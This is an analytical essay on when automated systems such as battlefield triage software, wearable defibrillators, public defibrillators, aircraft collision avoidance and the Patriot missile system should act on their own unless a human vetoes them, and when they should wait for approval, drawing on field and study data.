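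The U.S. Army tried triage sensors with medics in the field in May 2026, during an exercise in Poland. Hepburn reports in *Accelerating Lifesaving Tech Through the Army's Innovation Engine* that six vendors, chosen from 198 submissions, equipped soldiers for a full mass casualty scenario. According to EIN Presswire's *The 68th Theater Medical Command hosts autonomous triage and treatment challenge*, planners wanted to know whether the systems gave useful information, interfered with care and would earn medics' trust. No counts of accepted and rejected alerts appear to be public.

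### The DARPA Triage Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the U.S. military, ran a three-year contest for machines that find and assess casualties. Medics and robots first worked together in the 2025 round (DARPA, 2025). RoboScout won the final in Texas in November 2026.

UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*, drawing on reporting by the technology site Ars Technica, says that robots worked with two medics in two 25-minute scenarios, a tornado at an outdoor market and a night attack on a military base. RoboScout and its medics found every casualty and identified three people who at first seemed stable but were getting worse from internal bleeding. Medics without robots found about half of the casualties.

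After DARPA's triage contest, the agency's director said it had decisively proven the value of human-machine teams (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*). The contest is good evidence that robots help medics find people, but it is weaker evidence on injuries because actors and manikins played the casualties. UA.News reports that Jeremy Pamplin, who manages the programme, wants the teams' models checked on data from real trauma patients because developers trained them mostly in simulated conditions.

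The contest provides little evidence about defaults because its scoring did not measure how often medics followed a wrong pin or ignored a correct one. According to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, half the score depended on how quickly and accurately the machines found and rated casualties, 20% on the share of severely injured people whom medics treated in time, and 30% on choosing whom to evacuate.

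Teams also earned 15 extra points if their machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of a scenario. Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026) reports that RoboScout's operators used manual control for almost 40% of each run, about as much as the bonus allowed. A medic near the front line may lack such operators or a network to carry the pins.

### Delegating to software that shares the medic's values

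A second DARPA programme, In the Moment, studies delegation directly. According to DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), its hypothesis is that people will be more willing to leave hard decisions to software that they can align with their own way of deciding. The programme studies choices on which experts disagree, such as whether to stay with a patient or search for others.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 military medical staff in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They first measured how much each participant's triage decisions depended on the patient's blame for the situation, whether the patient belonged to the participant's unit, the participant's own safety, and the wish to search for more casualties. They then showed each participant decisions by several AI systems, some close to that participant's profile and some far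 from it.

Participants had more trust in the more closely aligned systems, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. Given a choice between an aligned system and an unaligned one, they picked the aligned one 85% of the time. This is not strong evidence of support for delegation, because participants had to choose one of the two systems and could not opt to keep the decision themselves.

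Aligning software with a person's values can also lead it away from medical need. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a test in which a thief had worse injuries than the person who had tried to stop him. The baseline software treated the thief first. After the researchers set it to give great weight to moral desert, it treated the other person first, although the laws of war allow only medical urgency to decide the order of treatment. Medics may also trust aligned software without checking it, because it ranks casualties as they would. Mistakes that the medic and the software share would then go uncorrected, whether the device acts unless vetoed or recommends and waits.

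Developers disagree about how much autonomy these systems should eventually have. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, from Kitware, a software company that built some of the systems, describes the programme's second phase as a step towards "human-off-the-loop delegation". *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025), by a team from the Triage Challenge, says a human will stay in the loop and the software will play a supporting role.

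### Twelve casualties and one medic

Suppose a medic has twelve casualties, listed by urgency on a tablet, and needs about six minutes for each. While the medic is treating casualty 1, the software detects a rising pulse in casualty 9, a possible sign of internal bleeding, and calculates that he should move to second place.

A list that reorders itself puts casualty 9 next and flags the change, with the time, the reason and a button to restore the old order. A list that waits for approval keeps casualty 2 next and shows a prompt. A medic who reads the whole screen will make the same choice either way, but a tired medic who reads only the next name will go to casualty 9 with the first list and casualty 2 with the second. If the prompt on the second list stays unread, casualty 9 waits another 42 minutes behind seven other people.

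An invented example shows how lopsided this is. In it, each minute of delay adds 0.2 percentage points to a stable casualty's risk of death and one point to that of a casualty with hidden bleeding. If the software is right, the unread prompt adds 42 points to casualty 9's risk and takes a total of 8.4 points off the seven others' risks, a net harm of 33.6 points. If it is wrong, a medic who trusts the reordered list spends a minute finding out that casualty 9 is fine, which adds a total of 1.4 points to the seven others' risks. With these numbers, reordering is the better default as long as more than 4% of unanswered upgrades are right.

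In practice the threshold should be somewhat higher, because a medic who repeatedly finds healthy people at the top of the list will stop trusting it. The list should also change only between patients. If its order changes with every brief fluctuation in a reading, the medic may lose track of who has been treated.

Suppose instead that the software is about to mark casualty 2 as expectant because a drone's camera detects no chest movement. He is alive but unconscious under a heavy coat, bleeding slowly from a wound the medic could treat. The medic has both hands in casualty 1's wound and misses the countdown, so the software moves casualty 2 to the bottom of the list. The medic reaches him after the ten others, an hour later than planned. At one point a minute, he loses 60 points. The others gain 12 points between them by being seen sooner, so the net harm is 48 points.

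If the downgrade was right and the software had waited for approval, the medic would have gone to the man and taken perhaps two minutes to recognise that he was dying. That would have delayed ten people by the same amount, a loss of 4 points. Acting is the better default only if at least 92% of unanswered downgrades are right. Even if the medic had spent the full six minutes with him, the threshold would be 80%.

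There is no good evidence that any triage software is that reliable about who will die. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review from a much calmer setting, found that programs rated between 2% and 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were. Those are shares of all ratings, and the share of errors could be much higher among the few casualties whom software would mark as expectant.

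A smaller downgrade is less dangerous. Moving casualty 2 down two places adds 12 minutes to his wait instead of 60, and he still gets a visit. Software could reasonably make such changes without approval and ask for it before any change that takes a person off the medic's round.

Evacuation is harder, since a vehicle may be about to leave with one free seat while the medic cannot answer. If the software waits, the seat could go to casualty 2, who is dying. The software could instead offer it to somebody more likely to benefit, without marking casualty 2 as expectant or changing his place on the list. If the medic is gone, the order of the list makes no difference until somebody reads it, and only the alerts and the vehicles can still help.

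## Medical devices in service that act unless stopped

The wearable cardioverter-defibrillator is a vest that detects a deadly heart rhythm and shocks the wearer unless the wearer stops it. Like insulin pumps that suspend themselves, it has been in everyday use for years with act-unless-vetoed as its default. Doctors therefore have records of what thousands of people did when an alarm warned them that treatment was coming.

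The wearable defibrillator vest is for people whose risk of sudden cardiac death is high for a few weeks or months, such as those who have just had a heart attack or are waiting to have an infected implanted defibrillator replaced. It treats two rhythms. In ventricular tachycardia, the heart's main pumping chambers beat too fast but often still move enough blood to keep the person awake. In ventricular fibrillation, they quiver and pump almost no blood, so the person passes out within seconds and usually dies unless shocked.

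### From detection to shock

Most of the research concerns one model, the LifeVest. According to *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* (Kovacs, Burri and colleagues, 2021), its software needs five or six seconds to recognise a dangerous rhythm and another ten to confirm it before the alarms start.

ZOLL, which makes the LifeVest, describes the sequence in a brochure for doctors. The vest first vibrates against the skin, then sounds a siren that gets louder. A voice warns the wearer that a shock is possible. The pads release a gel that improves contact with the skin, and the voice tells bystanders to keep clear. The vest then delivers the shock and can give up to four more if the rhythm continues.

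To stop a shock from a LifeVest wearable defibrillator, the wearer must press and hold two buttons. The older *LifeVest System WCD 3100 Training Manual* explains that people who lose consciousness cannot hold the buttons, so the sequence continues. The veto therefore ends when the wearer is no longer fit to use it. By contrast, if a medic pressed a cancel button on a resuscitation pump to stop an increase in flow and then left, the old flow would continue until the software made a new proposal, even if the casualty got much worse.

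The length of the warning depends on the rhythm. In *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (2024), a study of 134 patients at a Berlin hospital, most vests gave 60 seconds' warning for tachycardia, with a detection threshold of 150 to 160 beats a minute, and 25 seconds for fibrillation, usually with a threshold of 200 to 210.

According to *Wearable Cardioverter-defibrillators for the Prevention of Sudden Cardiac Death*, a meta-analysis, the chance of survival falls by 3% to 10% for each minute that defibrillation is delayed. At that rate, a 25-second warning lowers it by about 1% to 4%. The longer warning for tachycardia makes sense because the heart may still be pumping and the wearer is more likely to be awake and able to answer.

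### What a press tells the device

The veto works well in the wearable defibrillator because the wearer's response also "acts as a test of consciousness", as Chung, Szymkiewicz and colleagues (2010) write in *Aggregate National Experience with the Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator*. A person whose heart is fibrillating cannot hold a button for long. If the wearer does hold it, either the electrodes have picked up noise or the heart is still pumping enough blood to keep the wearer conscious. If nobody presses it, the alarm is much more likely to be right. Silence is therefore a reason for the vest to act, whereas in Inagaki's example of the drowsy driver it was a reason for the car not to act.

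Kovacs and colleagues analysed a Swiss registry of 456 patients, who wore a defibrillator vest for two months on average and set off 10,653 alarms. In 72% of these, the suspicious signal lasted less than 30 seconds. The researchers examined the recordings of the 2,996 longer ones and found that 91% came from artefacts, meaning electrical noise from causes such as poor skin contact. Only 111 were dangerous rhythms. Patients held off the shock themselves in 89 of the 111, and the vest delivered a shock in 17. It gave no unneeded shocks.

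Only 17 of the 2,996 longer alarms (0.6%) ended in a shock, and all 17 shocks were for a real rhythm. The comparison of the two defaults depends on the chance that a proposal is right when nobody has answered it. Here the answers raised that chance from a few per cent to 100%, though part of the increase probably came from false alarms that stopped by themselves when the noise did.

Most wearers who held off a shock during a real tachycardia were using the vest as its designers intended. They were awake, and they could go to hospital for treatment instead of receiving a painful shock at home. The American College of Cardiology's *Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator in High-Risk Cardiac Patients* (2015) reports the same pattern in a registry of 2,000 patients. They had 120 sustained episodes of tachycardia or fibrillation, and patients prevented a shock in most of the tachycardias by pressing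 the buttons.

### When the wearer doesn't answer

Silence can also mean that the wearer is asleep. Chung and colleagues studied 3,569 Americans who wore the vest between 2002 and 2006, and 67 of them received a shock they did not need. The patients gave these reasons for not pressing the buttons:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent in responding, or unconcerned | 32.4% |
| Asleep | 26.5% |
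| Physically or mentally unable to respond | 11.8% |
| Did not remember why | 10.3% |
| Did not remember the training | 10.3% |
| Some mental or physical obstacle at the time | 4.4% |
| Did not hear the alarms | 4.4% |

Nearly half of the patients were asleep, unable to respond, hindered or out of earshot. Most of the others could presumably have pressed the button to prevent a powerful electric shock to their own chest, but didn't. Medics have less at stake personally, so a countdown on a casualty's pump may not get their attention any more reliably.

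The study also gives a rough response probability. Sustained false detections were five times as common as unneeded shocks, so if each detection would otherwise have led to a shock, wearers stopped about four in five shocks. A busy medic would probably stop fewer, since the wearers had been trained, had one device to deal with and felt it vibrate against their skin. The review *Sudden cardiac death while waiting* adds that doctors should choose patients who can understand and follow the instructions.

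The table below compares shocks across four groups of LifeVest users. VEST was a randomised trial in people who had recently had a heart attack. *Wearable Defibrillator Lowers Sudden Cardiac Death Only When You Wear It* (University of California, San Francisco, 2018) summarises the trial's results.

| Group | People with the vest | Received a needed shock | Received an unneeded shock |
|---|---|---|---|
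| American registry | 3,569 | 59 (1.7%) | 67 (1.9%) |
| VEST trial | 1,524 | 20 (1.3%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Swiss registry | 456 | 17 episodes | 0 |
| Berlin study | 134 | 3 (2.2%) | 0 |

None of the 134 people in Berlin received an unneeded shock, which is unremarkable because one would expect only two or three even at the American rate. The Swiss count of zero is more impressive, since the American rate would have produced nearly nine.

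In the American registry, more people received an unneeded shock than a needed one, but shocking when the patient did not respond was still clearly the better default. The first shock ended the dangerous rhythm in 79 of 80 events, and the patient survived in 72. An unneeded shock is painful and occasionally dangerous, since it can set off a fatal rhythm, but most people whose heart is fibrillating will die if nobody shocks them. This difference in harm can justify acting by default even when half the shocks are unneeded.

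### Pressing for somebody else

The consciousness test works only if the wearer presses the buttons, because a press by someone else, such as a frightened relative, would give the device false evidence that the patient is awake. On a card for ambulance crews, ZOLL therefore states that only the patient should press the buttons, and tells crews to stop chest compressions and avoid touching the patient while the vest prepares to shock. Kestra, which makes a rival vest called the ASSURE, gives families the same instruction about the button.

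Interference of this kind has probably led to at least one death. Eight people in the American registry died after a shock had ended a dangerous rhythm. In one case, the rhythm came back minutes later and the patient's spouse prevented a second shock. Chung and colleagues don't say whether the spouse used the buttons. Four of the others died of further rhythm disturbances after professional help had arrived. Two had fallen in positions that disrupted the electrodes' signal, and pacemaker pulses kept the software from detecting the last patient's fibrillation.

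Wearers can also hold off a shock for too long. One man in the American registry delayed a shock for ten minutes while he was awake with a sustained tachycardia, then allowed it. It failed, as did four more shocks in the ambulance and the emergency department, before drugs restored a normal rhythm. In VEST, 69 wearers stopped at least one shock. Three of them received a needed shock within a few minutes and died anyway. Nobody can tell whether an earlier shock would have saved them, but the cases show that a wearer who is able to press the buttons may not stay well. Requiring wearers to hold the buttons down limits this danger, because the vest can act as soon as they let go.

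### The cost of false alarms

The Berlin vests raised 3,019 false alarms, 2,917 of them caused by artefacts. The others occurred when the software misclassified a less dangerous rhythm as tachycardia or fibrillation. Patients pressed the buttons to stop 1,842 of the false alarms (61%), and the rest ended without a press. Those who pressed did so an average of 1.9 times per alarm. The vests detected only about two dozen real episodes in the same period.

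That averages about one false alarm for every three days of wear across all 134 patients, but 56 had none and a few must have had hundreds. The stress of repeatedly stopping the alarms often made patients' hearts race, and because a fast heartbeat can trigger the vest, this might cause further alarms.

The buttons prevented unneeded shocks, but the alarms still led people to take the vest off. Ten Berlin patients stopped wearing it early, for reasons including discomfort, frequent false alarms and a fear of being mistaken for an assassin. One of them, who stopped because of the artefact alarms, then suffered sudden cardiac death. Another patient died after taking the vest off to shower.

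On average, false alarms did not seem to reduce wearing time. The Swiss patients with three or more alarms a month wore the vest for 20.8 hours a day, compared with 20.7 for the others. In Berlin, patients with more false alarms wore it for longer. But wearing a vest for more hours also allows more false alarms to occur, which could hide a discouraging effect. One death is too few to estimate how often alarms lead people to abandon the vest.

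The VEST trial found no statistically significant difference in sudden deaths between people given the vest and those who were not. Of the 48 people in the vest group who died, only 12 were wearing it at the time. Death rates were much lower while people were wearing the vest, though this may be partly because more careful or healthier patients kept it on.

A medic can easily abandon a device by switching it off or leaving it in the bag. This is a particular risk with act-unless-vetoed devices, because the user can't safely ignore a false alarm. A pump that announces many needless changes demands more of a medic's attention than one that only suggests them, and the medic may decide it isn't worth using.

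### Fewer false alarms

Newer devices have reduced this burden considerably. Poole, Gleva and colleagues (2022), in *A wearable cardioverter defibrillator with a low false alarm rate*, gave the ASSURE vest to 130 people who already had an implanted defibrillator, so the implant could serve as a check on the vest. The vest recorded three false shock alarms, about one per 1,333 days of wear. The researchers' goal had been one every 3.4 days, close to the rate in Berlin. The vest missed none of the dangerous rhythms that the implants recorded and that met its criteria, but its own recordings contained only four such rhythms. The researchers had switched off the shocks and alarms, so the study could not test how wearers respond.

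A much larger study of the ASSURE in ordinary use followed 21,612 patients. DAIC's *Wearable Defibrillators Study Confirms Effectiveness, Safety of Kestra’s ASSURE Device* (2025), which carries the company's announcement, reports that 94% of them had no false shock alarm. In Berlin, only 42% of patients had none, although the two studies may count alarms differently. The ASSURE's rate of unneeded shocks was 0.65 per 100 patient-months. The Jewel, an adhesive patch, had a rate of 0.36 in a study of 305 patients, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Wearable Defibrillator for Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2024).

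Unneeded shocks have fallen less steeply than false alarms. In the American registry, 1.4% of patients a month received one, only about twice the ASSURE's rate. This might be because wearers of the older vest were already stopping most false alarms by hand, so better software had fewer shocks left to prevent. Wearers who almost never hear an alarm may also be slower to react when one sounds. The studies differ too much in their patients and methods to tell these explanations apart.

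### Public defibrillators

The defibrillators in stations and offices come with either default. A rescuer sticks two pads on a collapsed person's chest, and the software analyses the heart rhythm. If it finds a rhythm that a shock could end, a semi-automatic model charges and tells the rescuer to press a button. A fully automatic model warns everyone to stand clear and delivers the shock after a countdown.

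The shock button on a semi-automatic defibrillator resembles a recommend-and-wait prompt, but the rescuer who presses it is not checking the diagnosis. Few passers-by can read a heart tracing, and the button works only after the software has advised a shock. The rescuer can check whether anybody is touching the patient, so requiring approval protects bystanders, whereas the buttons on the wearable vest protect the patient. A medic approving a pump's new flow rate might be expected to check both the casualty and the equipment, which is harder than checking only one of them.

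Whether a semi-automatic or fully automatic defibrillator is better for untrained rescuers depends on two risks. The rescuer may never press the button on a semi-automatic model, and somebody may still be touching the patient when a fully automatic one delivers the shock. In *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* (Beckers, Fries and colleagues, 2005), 236 first-year medical students used semi-automatic or automatic defibrillators in a mock cardiac arrest before and after brief instructions, and performed better afterwards. This supports some training with either model, but it does not settle which default is safer.

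An invented example suggests how the two failures compare. Suppose a rescuer never presses the button and an ambulance crew delivers the shock six minutes later. At 3 to 10 percentage points a minute, the delay reduces the patient's chance of survival by roughly 18 to 60 points, and this example uses 30. Suppose also that one in every hundred people who touch the patient during a shock dies, which is probably far too pessimistic. A missed press then does as much harm as 30 people touching the patient during a shock, so the fully automatic model is better unless it causes more than 30 extra contacts for every missed press it prevents. Some people would give more weight to harming a healthy volunteer than to failing to save a patient, but that preference would have to be very strong to reverse the result.

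Delaying a shock does much less harm than never giving it. A ten-second hesitation by the rescuer lowers the patient's chance of survival by about 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, a study of 3,723 people who collapsed in front of witnesses, also found that the effect of delay builds slowly. The first shock ended the fibrillation in 95% of cases when it came within a minute, and in 75% when it took more than 16 minutes.

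Whether a public defibrillator delivers the shock itself or waits for someone to press a button usually makes little difference in practice. It does nothing until somebody has attached the pads, and that person is still beside the patient when the prompt comes, so they are likely to respond. A defibrillator vest has to work when its wearer is alone and unconscious, so waiting for approval would make it useless.

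### A casualty who cannot press

The vest relies on the patient to answer its consciousness test, and many casualties can't. A wounded soldier may be unconscious from blood loss or a head injury, or a medic may have sedated him. He would then fail the test every time, whatever his heart was doing.

The Swiss figures give an idea of what the vest would do to such a casualty. It delivered 17 shocks, and if nobody had been able to press the buttons, it could have given up to 2,979 more, or about 175 for each one delivered. The real number would be lower, because many of the false alarms would have ended in time and a motionless patient causes fewer artefacts. Some of the tachycardias that wearers held off would also warrant a shock in an unconscious person. But a moving vehicle would shake the electrodes and cause more artefacts, and a medic would soon switch off a device that kept shocking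 a casualty for no reason.

A medic's silence is a poor substitute for the wearer's, because it usually means only that the medic is busy. The device needs evidence independent of the sensor that raised the alarm, such as a second way of measuring the pulse. Public defibrillators get part of this evidence from the rescuer, who attaches the pads only after seeing that the person has collapsed. A medic could similarly confirm that a casualty is bleeding before starting the pump, although this information goes out of date once the medic leaves.

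Medics already treat confusion as a possible sign of shock, and the vest suggests that a pump could also check a casualty's responses. When a reading looks implausible, the pump could ask an awake casualty to squeeze a button. If the cuff shows almost no blood pressure and the casualty squeezes at once, the cuff is probably wrong. A squeeze would be less useful at a mean pressure of 52, because a person can be awake at that pressure and still need blood. A missing answer would be weak evidence in either case, since the casualty might be in pain, deafened by an explosion or asleep.

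The casualty should probably not have a veto over the treatment itself. A defibrillator vest can let its wearer refuse a shock because someone who is able to refuse usually doesn't need one immediately. A tourniquet is different because it hurts a conscious person most when it is tight enough to stop the bleeding. A casualty with a release button could press it to relieve the pain and bleed to death.

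## Service records from aviation and air defence

Pilots and missile crews, like wearers of defibrillator vests, sometimes leave an alarm unanswered because they cannot respond, are busy, or trust the machine. Four systems have been used in real emergencies where this can happen. The collision warning system in airliners only advises the pilots. Automatic ground collision avoidance and emergency autoland take over if the pilot does not respond, and the Patriot missile system can either wait for approval or fire by itself.

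### Advice that two crews have to follow

According to Inagaki's *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005), TCAS, the airliner collision avoidance system, gives spoken advice 15 to 35 seconds before two aircraft would be closest. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate to advise one crew to climb and the other to descend.

That coordination failed on 1 July 2002 near Überlingen in southern Germany, where a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were flying at the same height on crossing paths. According to the German accident investigators, a controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed the advice, but the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, so both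 aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board died.

The controller was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, and was also guiding a late arrival into another airport. Maintenance work had switched off a visual warning that might have alerted him earlier, and his screen did not show what TCAS had advised. A doctor advising a medic by radio, without seeing the pump's proposal, could likewise tell the medic to stop the fluid just as the pump recommends more. The doctor's screen should therefore show the proposal, and the unit should agree beforehand on which advice to follow when the two conflict.

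International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller disagrees. It is less clear that the machine should take priority over the doctor in casualty care. TCAS has better information about the other aircraft's height than the controller does, while a pump with a slipped cuff may have worse information than the doctor.

Inagaki points out that pilots take a risk when they disregard TCAS advice while the other crew's advice assumes they will comply. A controller that gives both blood and norepinephrine similarly computes the two doses together. If a medic approves the drug and rejects the blood, the casualty's blood pressure may look better while he is still short of blood. The device should ask the medic to approve the combination, or recompute the drug dose if the medic rejects the blood.

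Following the advice promptly is not always enough either. Inagaki describes a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots began to climb immediately after a ground proximity warning, but forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent. He suggests that the aircraft could have retracted them automatically, since hardly any pilot would want full thrust and speed brakes together. A medic might similarly approve a higher flow while an old, low pressure target is still set, which would make the pump stop too early. The prompt should then show the contradiction.

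Airbus has since let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre that TCAS advises. European regulators approved this on the A380 in 2009, and Airbus later offered it on other models. If the autopilot is on, it begins the climb or descent by itself, but the pilots can disconnect it. This moves the action from level 4 to about level 7 on the ten-level scale. Pilots who do nothing now comply with the advice instead of disobeying it. The change might have prevented the Überlingen collision, although a crew determined to obey the controller could still have disconnected the autopilot.

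### Taking over at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they pass out in a hard turn or lose their sense of which way is up. Such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine. Amy Burns, who managed the collision avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the magazine that engineers had fitted the F-16 with six different warning systems without changing its accident rate per flight hour. Unconscious pilots could not respond. Others found that the warnings came too early and ignored them or switched them off.

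That is probably the best field evidence against relying on a human response when the human may be incapacitated, although it comes from someone whose own programme was the alternative. Responding to a warning is harder than answering a recommend-and-wait prompt, because the pilot has to fly the recovery, but the unconscious pilots could not have done either.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service in 2014. The pilot loads a terrain map before takeoff. In flight, the system constantly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it pulled up now. If that path is about to touch the terrain, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

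The designers had to decide how late the collision avoidance system should act. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. Their anxiety ratings then showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Burns puts their limit at about 1.5 seconds from impact. The system acts when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, which is too late for a pilot to recover unaided.

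As the danger of hitting the ground grows, Auto GCAS moves two arrows together on the pilot's display, and it sounds a warning before taking over. Host, in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, describes it as prompting the pilot and taking control if there is no response, which is act-unless-vetoed. Nobody can weigh up a proposal in under a second, so the veto works differently here. A pilot who is awake and sees the ground pulls up well before the system would act, so if it does act, the pilot's inaction is strong evidence that something is wrong.

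The late trigger also makes the record of saves unusually believable, since few of the pilots could have recovered alone. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved, including a student who had lost consciousness. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) adds three F-22s, for a total of 15 aircraft and 16 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division still gave the F-16 figures as at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The F-16 count has not changed since April 2022. The company may be repeating an old figure, so the true total may be higher.

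The Air Force does not appear to have published how often Auto GCAS activates needlessly in service. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. By the usual statistical rule, the true failure rate is therefore probably below about 1 in 560. These tests are evidence that the recovery works once it begins, but they provide little evidence about false alarms on ordinary missions.

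Indirect evidence suggests that false alarms are rare. Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and the 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed said they trusted it mainly because it avoids false alarms. The U.S. Navy is about to install it on two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. However, test pilots know the system far better than squadron pilots do, and commanders, rather than pilots, decide what to install.

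### Ranking the rescue third

Lyons and colleagues list three design rules for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision comes last because pilots would switch off a system that interfered with their missions, and a system that is off cannot prevent crashes. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened before.

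A medical version of these rules might rank a cap on total fluid first, avoiding needless interruptions second and restoring blood pressure third. That order seems right while a medic is beside the casualty. Once the medic has left, there is nobody to interrupt, so restoring blood pressure should rank higher.

The last-moment trigger is harder to copy in casualty care, because a bleeding casualty loses blood throughout the wait, whereas a diving aircraft is unharmed until it hits the ground. The trigger does suit treatments that can be delayed harmlessly up to a point, such as switching to a new bag of fluid when the old one is nearly empty.

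Designers could more easily copy the way Auto GCAS measures danger. Earlier systems used a fixed altitude, which triggered them too late in a steep dive and too early in a shallow one. Auto GCAS uses the time left before impact. A pump with a fixed threshold of 65 would ignore a casualty whose mean pressure is 70 and falling by 5 a minute, but react to one who is steady at 62. If 50 is the danger level, the first casualty has four minutes left and the second is in no immediate danger. The pump's estimate would be much rougher than a fighter's, since the pressure at which a particular casualty will collapse isn't known in advance, as terrain is, and a trend needs several readings from an unreliable cuff.

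Burns acknowledged that the automatic recovery could also cause harm by pulling an aircraft up into another one flying above it. Her team therefore developed a companion system that exchanges data between aircraft and chooses among nine manoeuvres, one of which holds the controls until the danger has passed. The two systems needed rules for resolving conflicting commands. A tourniquet and a pump controlled by one program also need such rules, for example to stop the pump raising the pressure while the tourniquet is loose.

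### A landing that nobody stopped

Emergency autoland is designed for pilots who stop responding. Garmin, a navigation company, received approval for its version in 2020 and sells it for light aircraft. The system takes over when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft, or when somebody on board switches it on. It finds an airport, notifies the control tower and lands.

SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* describes Autoland's first use in a real emergency, in late December 2025. A Beechcraft Super King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure, which can make people pass out from lack of oxygen. Air traffic control could not reach the pilots. Autoland flew the aircraft to an airport near Denver and landed it safely.

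The pilots were apparently not incapacitated. The aircraft's owner, Buffalo River Aviation, said they put on oxygen masks immediately and were ready to take back control if the system malfunctioned. The company had an interest in presenting its crew as competent, and the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration was still investigating when SlashGear reported the landing, but none of the reported facts contradict the company's account.

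If this account is right, the pilots had the rest of the flight to veto the landing and chose to let it continue. A lesson note from the Royal Australian Air Force presents the event as automation supporting a crew under stress, which fits the owner's account better than calling it a rescue does. A medic might use a pump in the same way, watching the countdown and letting it expire because the proposal looks right. A log that recorded "no response" would not show that the medic had agreed, which is another reason to give the pump a button for agreeing early.

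The landing also shows how little harm a wrong guess can do. An unneeded autoland diverts a flight and occupies an airport for a while. The pilots can take over at any time before touchdown, whereas a medic cannot take back blood that the pump has already given. One successful landing gives no useful estimate of how often the system would fail.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computer classifies whatever the radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which suits ballistic missiles because they arrive quickly.

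During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed all three people in them. On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado that was returning to base. The computer had classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, the battery crew had about a minute to decide. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working. The inquiry found that the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

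On 2 April, another battery shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18. In *Army of None*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. A commander ordered the crew to bring the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

According to Scharre, people chose to fire on the Tornado, whereas the system fired on the F/A-18 by default. Approval did not protect the British crew, because the operators had little information beyond the computer's classification. In the F/A-18 case, holding back the launchers had worked as a veto, which the order accidentally removed. A pump could fail in the same way if a medic pauses it to move a casualty and a colleague then presses "resume", unaware that an increase in flow is pending. After a pause, the pump should announce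 the increase again and restart the countdown.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the U.S. Department of Defense, reported on Patriot in January 2005. It found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had misclassified one sortie in 5,000 as a missile, it would have produced about eight false targets, nearly as many as the real ones. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

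John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for many years, doubts that this is enough without better training. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that automation had turned operators into supervisors of a process they did not understand well enough to question. Their training consisted largely of rote drills, which do not prepare anyone to spot an unusual error. In his view, supervising an automated system takes more expertise than the Army assumed, because automation leaves operators with only the difficult cases.

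Hawley's point applies strongly to medics, who have many other skills to maintain. If a unit cannot give them regular practice with a pump that sometimes makes mistakes, it should assume that they will veto few of its errors, and limit what the pump can do by itself.

### Triggers, timing and harm

| System | If nobody responds | Time for a human to respond | Harm if the action is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
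| TCAS without the autopilot | Nothing | 5 seconds to begin the manoeuvre | An unneeded climb or descent |
| Auto GCAS | Flies the recovery | Under a second after the trigger, but the display gives earlier notice | A hard pull-up, and a small risk of hitting another aircraft |
| Emergency autoland | Lands the aircraft | Until touchdown | A diverted flight |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Fires | From seconds to about a minute | The death of a friendly crew |

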